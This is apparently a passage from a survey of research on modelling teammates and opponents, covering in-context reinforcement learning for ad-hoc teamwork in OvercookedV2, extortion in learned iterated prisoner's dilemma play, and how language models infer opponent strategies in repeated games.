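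If the estimated ceiling for a teammate is too low, every agent's score with that teammate is too high. The error can also change the ranking of two agents, because it gives that teammate more weight in the average. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 with each of two teammates, but the estimate for the second is 50.

| | Return with first teammate | Return with second teammate | True average score | Reported average score |
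|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Agent Y | 70 | 52 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Agent X is better on the true scale, but Agent Y scores higher because the second teammate counts twice as much as it should. Agent Y's return of 52 shows that the estimated ceiling is too low. Had the return been 48, the ceiling would still have been wrong, but the error would have gone unnoticed. Raising a ceiling whenever an agent exceeds it improves the estimate but does not show how far the estimate still is from the true value.

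This problem affects small differences between methods more than large ones. PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA all played with the same teammates and were scored against the same ceilings, so an error in one teammate's ceiling changes only how much that teammate contributes to the average, not which method earned more with that teammate.

Errors in estimating best responses could have a greater effect on methods that use best responses to create training partners. ROTATE, for example, trains the current agent with teammates for which it falls far short of a best response. If ROTATE underestimates the best response to a difficult teammate, the shortfall looks small and the method may not select a partner the agent needs to practise with. *JaxAHT* recommends checking how sensitive such methods are to these errors, and suggests starting the search for a best response from an agent that already cooperates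 well with many partners.

Small games avoid the problem. For Kuhn poker, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes each opponent's ceiling exactly by working through every deal and every sequence of moves, so a score of 1 means the agent cannot do better. But the ratio works only for opponents with weaknesses. If the players take turns going first, the best possible result against an equilibrium opponent is to break even, so calculating the score would require dividing by zero.

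## Sequence models and language models facing new or changing players

In-context adaptation means that a trained network changes its behaviour as its record of the interaction grows, while its weights stay the same. The recurrent cooking agents that learned their partners' speeds from reward alone adapted this way, as did TransAM, the version of LIAM with a transformer encoder. A language model also does this when its prompt lists earlier rounds.

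Researchers hope that a transformer trained on records of many players will adapt to a new one without a separate model of that player. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two methods that had worked well on single-agent tasks.

### Learning from records of learning

Algorithm distillation starts with an ordinary learning algorithm. The researchers train a fresh agent with one fixed teammate and record everything it does, from its first random moves to its final, skilled play. They repeat this with many teammates. A transformer then learns to predict each recorded action $a_t$ from the history $h_t$ of observations, actions and rewards before it, by minimising

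$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

To predict well, the transformer has to model how the recorded agent improves from one episode to the next. If it learns that pattern, it should be able to improve in the same way as it plays with a new teammate.

The decision-pretrained transformer is instead trained to predict the action that the fully trained agent would choose. Its input is the current observation and a set of earlier steps with the same teammate. These steps can be in any order because they serve to identify the teammate.

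In the matching game, the fully trained agent plays A with an A-type and B with a B-type. After one A from its partner, a decision-pretrained transformer would therefore learn to give A a probability of 0.8, the probability that the partner is an A-type. If it samples its action from that prediction, it earns $0.8 \times 0.68 + 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.61$ on average in the next round, while playing A earns 0.68. Jing and colleagues also point out that this method does not learn to explore. Here, the transformer is not trained to use a probe that reveals the partner's type, because the agent it imitates trained with a single partner and never had to identify its type.

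### New teammates in familiar and unfamiliar kitchens

The test game was OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked. Each cook sees only a five-by-five area around itself, and the recipe can change after every correct delivery. The team earns 20 points for the right soup and loses 20 for the wrong one. Jing and colleagues trained 80 teammates with reinforcement learning, partly using code from *JaxAHT*, and then trained a new PPO agent to cook with each of them. They kept 150 million of the 1.2 billion recorded steps, choosing those from the runs with the best final scores and the largest improvements.

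The test teammates were hand-written programs of four kinds. One looked up the recipe and followed it, one kept to its own part of the kitchen, one specialised in a job such as fetching ingredients, and one did whatever task seemed most valuable at the moment. In most situations, they chose different actions than the training teammates did. Each agent played 100 episodes with every test teammate, so it had plenty of time to adapt. The table gives average returns per episode.

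| Kitchen | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the familiar kitchens | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Familiar, "demo wide" | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Familiar, "test wide" | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| All six familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New, recipe visible only on the right | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| New, cramped room turned upside down | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
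| Both new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

On average, the trained agents did about as well as random actions in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones. But in the four kitchens in the first row, most of the soup seems to have come from the teammate. When the teammate was the program that picks the most valuable task, both methods scored 40 and random actions scored between 35 and 40. With the recipe-follower or the program that keeps to its own area, both methods scored 0. The trained agents clearly beat random actions in "demo wide". In "test wide", which accounts for much of the poor average, they lost points, probably by delivering the wrong soup, while an agent acting at random delivered almost nothing.

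The evidence on adaptation is more consistent. Returns should have risen over the 100 episodes if the agents were learning about their teammates, but they were hardly higher in the last 20 episodes than in the first 20. Larger networks improved scores modestly without changing this pattern. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network made little difference, as did training on return instead of imitation. The agents scored somewhat higher with unfamiliar teammates trained by the same algorithms as the familiar ones, but still barely improved as they played.

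The agents may also have had too short a record to learn from. By default they read the last 500 steps, or five episodes, which is about 3% of a recorded learning history and contains little of the improvement that algorithm distillation is supposed to copy. But extending the record to as many as 10,000 steps, about two thirds of a history, helped only a little.

Telling the agents what their teammate was doing also did not help much. Jing and colleagues gave the algorithm-distillation agent its teammate's true actions as an extra input. Its average return rose from 8.10 to 9.01 in familiar kitchens and fell from 2.57 to −0.45 in new ones. The rise of 0.91 means little because returns varied widely between teammates and kitchens, with a standard deviation of about 10 in the familiar ones. Jing and colleagues conclude that the agents' main problem is using information about a teammate, more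 than getting it.

The study recommends adding a part to the network that explicitly infers the partner's policy, but does not test one. Supplying actions as an input also differs from the approach of LIAM and MeLIBA, which train a network to predict them. The study does not estimate what a best response would have earned with each teammate, so it is unclear how much an agent could have gained by understanding its partner. A good cook should earn something even with an unhelpful teammate, so the scores of 0 may reflect poor cooking as much as poor modelling.

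### When the other player is learning too

All the teammates in the kitchen tests had fixed policies. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, mixed fixed players with learning ones in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. An agent's reward in each round depends on both choices:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
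|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

Each agent played half its training episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed player. A fixed player had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents received no label showing which kind of player they faced, so they had to infer it from the game.

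The researchers tried two ways of training a small recurrent network. One was A2C, which learns from reward. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards, and so includes an explicit model of the opponent. Before each move, PPI imagines how the next 15 rounds might go and estimates the value $\hat{Q}$ of each action. It then chooses with probabilities

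$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, \exp\big(\beta\, \hat{Q}(h, a)\big),$$

where $p$ is the network's prediction of its own action and $\beta$ sets how strongly the estimates change it.

Agents of both kinds learned to find a best response within an episode after training only against fixed players. For example, the best response is to defect against a player that always cooperates, and to cooperate with tit-for-tat until near the end. Weis and colleagues then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms.

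Suppose the new agent is an extorter that always defects after the adaptive agent has defected, and cooperates 60% of the time after it has cooperated. Cooperating always loses the adaptive agent 1 point in the current round, but it raises the chance that the extorter cooperates in the next round from 0 to 60%, which is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points. The adaptive agent's best response is therefore to keep cooperating, which earns it 0.2 points a round and earns the extorter 1.4.

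The adaptive agent may predict this opponent perfectly and still lose out, because it takes the opponent's policy as given. The opponent learned to extort only because the adaptive agent gives in. If the adaptive agent defected instead, it would lose 0.2 a round in the short term, but extortion would earn nothing, and the opponent would have a reason to learn a fairer policy.

In the experiments, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 a round and the PPI extorter about 0.9. The PPI extorter earned more than its victim, but slightly less than the 1 a round it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

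When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The PPI pairs ended up cooperating, but some A2C pairs later fell back into defection. When trained with the full mixture of fixed and learning players, agents using either method learned to cooperate with other learning agents. The A2C agents did so without a prediction task, so an explicit model of the other players was not necessary.

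The agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against other learners. They also did so when the researchers told each agent at the start of an episode whether its opponent was a learner or, if not, which fixed policy it followed. Against fixed players, such a label cannot lower the best attainable return, because the agent can ignore it. But here the label also changed what the other agents learned. Agents that knew their opponent no longer had to adapt during the game, so other learners could not gain by extorting them, and neither side had an incentive to stop defecting. The result comes from a single game with two actions, and Weis and colleagues do not show that it carries over to larger games.

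### How an old record misleads

An agent that assumes a fixed opponent can also go wrong by trusting old observations. Suppose the partner in the matching game is an A-type for 50 rounds and then becomes a B-type. The learner has seen about 30 more As than Bs by then, so it keeps playing A until the counts even out. That takes about another 50 rounds, during which it matches only 20% of the time. A learner that counted only the last ten rounds would switch much sooner, but it would make more mistakes with a partner that never changed.

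An opponent that learns from the agent's moves creates a further problem. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates it with a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two. Whether the player then takes one or two, it wins only if the opponent's next move is a mistake. If the opponent makes the same mistake in ten games and then finds the right reply, the player's strategy will have won all ten games but cannot win the next one.

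A player has to use a strategy to test it, which gives the opponent another chance to find the right reply. The poker program Libratus exploited this in a match of 120,000 hands by computing new responses, between sessions, to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most. Safe exploitation limits a player's losses when its model is out of date in this way, but it does not update the model.

An agent can learn to handle some changes if they occur in training, as the recurrent cooking agents did when their partner's speeds switched halfway through an episode. StratFormer, the poker transformer, was not trained on such changes. Caen and colleagues leave the problem of opponents changing strategy during a match to future work.

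### Following a language model's belief to its choice

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can use this text to follow how a judgement about an opponent develops. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as it played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned nothing. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%, but every game lasted 30 rounds.

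The model played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents. The researchers cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked it, in multiple-choice form, which of the five strategies the opponent was using and whether to cooperate or defect. They treated the probabilities it gave to the answers as its belief about the opponent's strategy and its intended action at that point.

In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. In round 14, it still leaned towards cooperation at the start of its reasoning. About halfway through that reasoning, after rereading the history several times, it correctly identified the opponent's strategy. Within the next five sentences, its probability of defecting rose sharply, and it stayed high.

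Across all 250 games, the belief again typically settled before the intended action. The belief settled after 29% to 88% of the reasoning, depending on the opponent, and the action after about 98%. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended action better than the reverse. The next table shows the average effect of the reasoning. Random guessing would identify the opponent correctly 20% of the time.

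| Opponent | Correct identification, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best action, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.02, 0.88 | 0.27, 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.91, 0.96 | 0.34, 0.94 |
| Random | 0.00, 0.26 | 0.32, 0.87 |
| Cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects | 0.10, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.71, 0.35 |

The model usually failed to recognise the random opponent but still chose the best action 87% of the time, because it tended to defect when unsure. Defection is the best reply to any opponent whose choices do not depend on the model's. The 0.88 in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks, because the model defected in most of those rounds. The score evidently counts defection as correct once the opponent has begun to retaliate, even though the model provoked the retaliation.

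Tit-for-tat was the one opponent against which reasoning made the model play worse. The best reply is to cooperate, and the model did so when it recognised the strategy. But it often abandoned a correct belief. In 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had held the right one earlier in the same reasoning.

Some of these errors were unavoidable given the information the model had. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating, and it would have to do so twice to restore cooperation with tit-for-tat. If the opponent never cooperates again, the model loses $1 + 0.7 = 1.7$ points on average, allowing for the chance that the game ends first. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the model gains about 3.7. Cooperating twice is therefore worthwhile if the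 model assigns tit-for-tat a probability above about 0.32. In practice, the model grew more confident as the game went on, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised a wrong belief.

The written reasoning recorded only part of the computation. In one round against tit-for-tat, the researchers decoded words about exploitation from the network's inner layers 605 tokens before exploitation appeared in the text. Their evidence for the order of belief and action is mostly correlational, though deleting single sentences did change the model's predictions for later sentences.

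### Finding patterns in rock-paper-scissors

More capable language models have done well at detecting fixed habits in a different game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat these more often than people did, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the game went on. Neither the models nor the people could exploit the most complex program.

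To describe how each player chose its moves, the researchers used an automated search to find short computer programs that predicted those moves, then examined the simplest program for each player that still predicted them well. The program for the human players counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models keep separate counts for each previous move, which helps greatly against an opponent that usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors. Such an opponent plays each move about equally often, so overall counts don't help predict its next move, but the separate counts soon do. The program for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table of counts.

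The fitted programs predict behaviour, but they may not match what happens inside a language model. They all assume that the opponent is not modelling the player in return, which is true only of the fixed-rule opponents. The other opponents look for patterns in the player's moves and play to beat them. People and language models generally won less often against these adaptive opponents.

### Good play without a good forecast

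A player can score well without predicting its opponent well. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) therefore evaluates score and prediction separately in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose 0 or 1. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider scores the opposite. The main opponents learned during a match, but they did so by known rules, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each of their moves.

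With two actions, a player only needs to know which one is more likely. Suppose the opponent will choose 1 with probability 0.6. The table compares three forecasts that a seeker might make.

| Forecast | Squared error | Seeker's choice | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.152 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.49 | 0.012 | 0 | −0.2 |

The forecast of 0.99 is far less accurate than 0.49 but leads to the better choice.

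The same thing happened with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Against one of the more sophisticated opponents, training on examples of good moves raised its score from −13.5 to 2.3 points a match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A version that also learned to write out its reasoning steps scored higher too. But when Xie and colleagues tested that version's forecasts, the average squared error was 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always forecasting 0.5.

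Training on the opponent's true probabilities made the forecasts much better, with an error of about 0.01, when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. Without that description, the error rose more than fourfold, so the model had mostly learned to predict opponents described in the prompt. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced the error on prompts without it by about a third.

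OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was similarly better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. When asked to report the opponent's belief, meaning the probability the opponent assigned to GPT-5.4's next move, it was less accurate than a constant guess. When given the true belief, it chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it relied on its own reports. Using the belief is fairly easy, since a hider that expects the seeker to choose 1 will lean towards 0, but the result does show that better knowledge of the opponent would have improved GPT-5.4's choices.

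Good play therefore did not require a good model of the opponent when one action suited every likely opponent, as defection did against the random player, or when a rough forecast was enough to choose the right move. A good model mattered against tit-for-tat, where mistaking the opponent for one that always defects led to the wrong reply.

Predicting an opponent's actions well was not always enough to win. During training, StratFormer's error in predicting poker actions fell from 1.10, the level of random guessing, to 0.59, but the program still lost to a player who called too often. Caen and colleagues conclude that a program must also learn to turn its predictions into a good strategy. Kalanther and colleagues likewise treat identifying an opponent and choosing a response as separate objectives.

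Asking a language model to state its prediction before it moves had mixed effects. Xie and colleagues had models name the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply before choosing. With this step, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 points more per match as hider, but there was no clear difference when it was the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B did the same against a simple opponent that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss, and scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider. The Qwen tests also differed in their prompts and settings, so the written prediction may not explain the whole drop.
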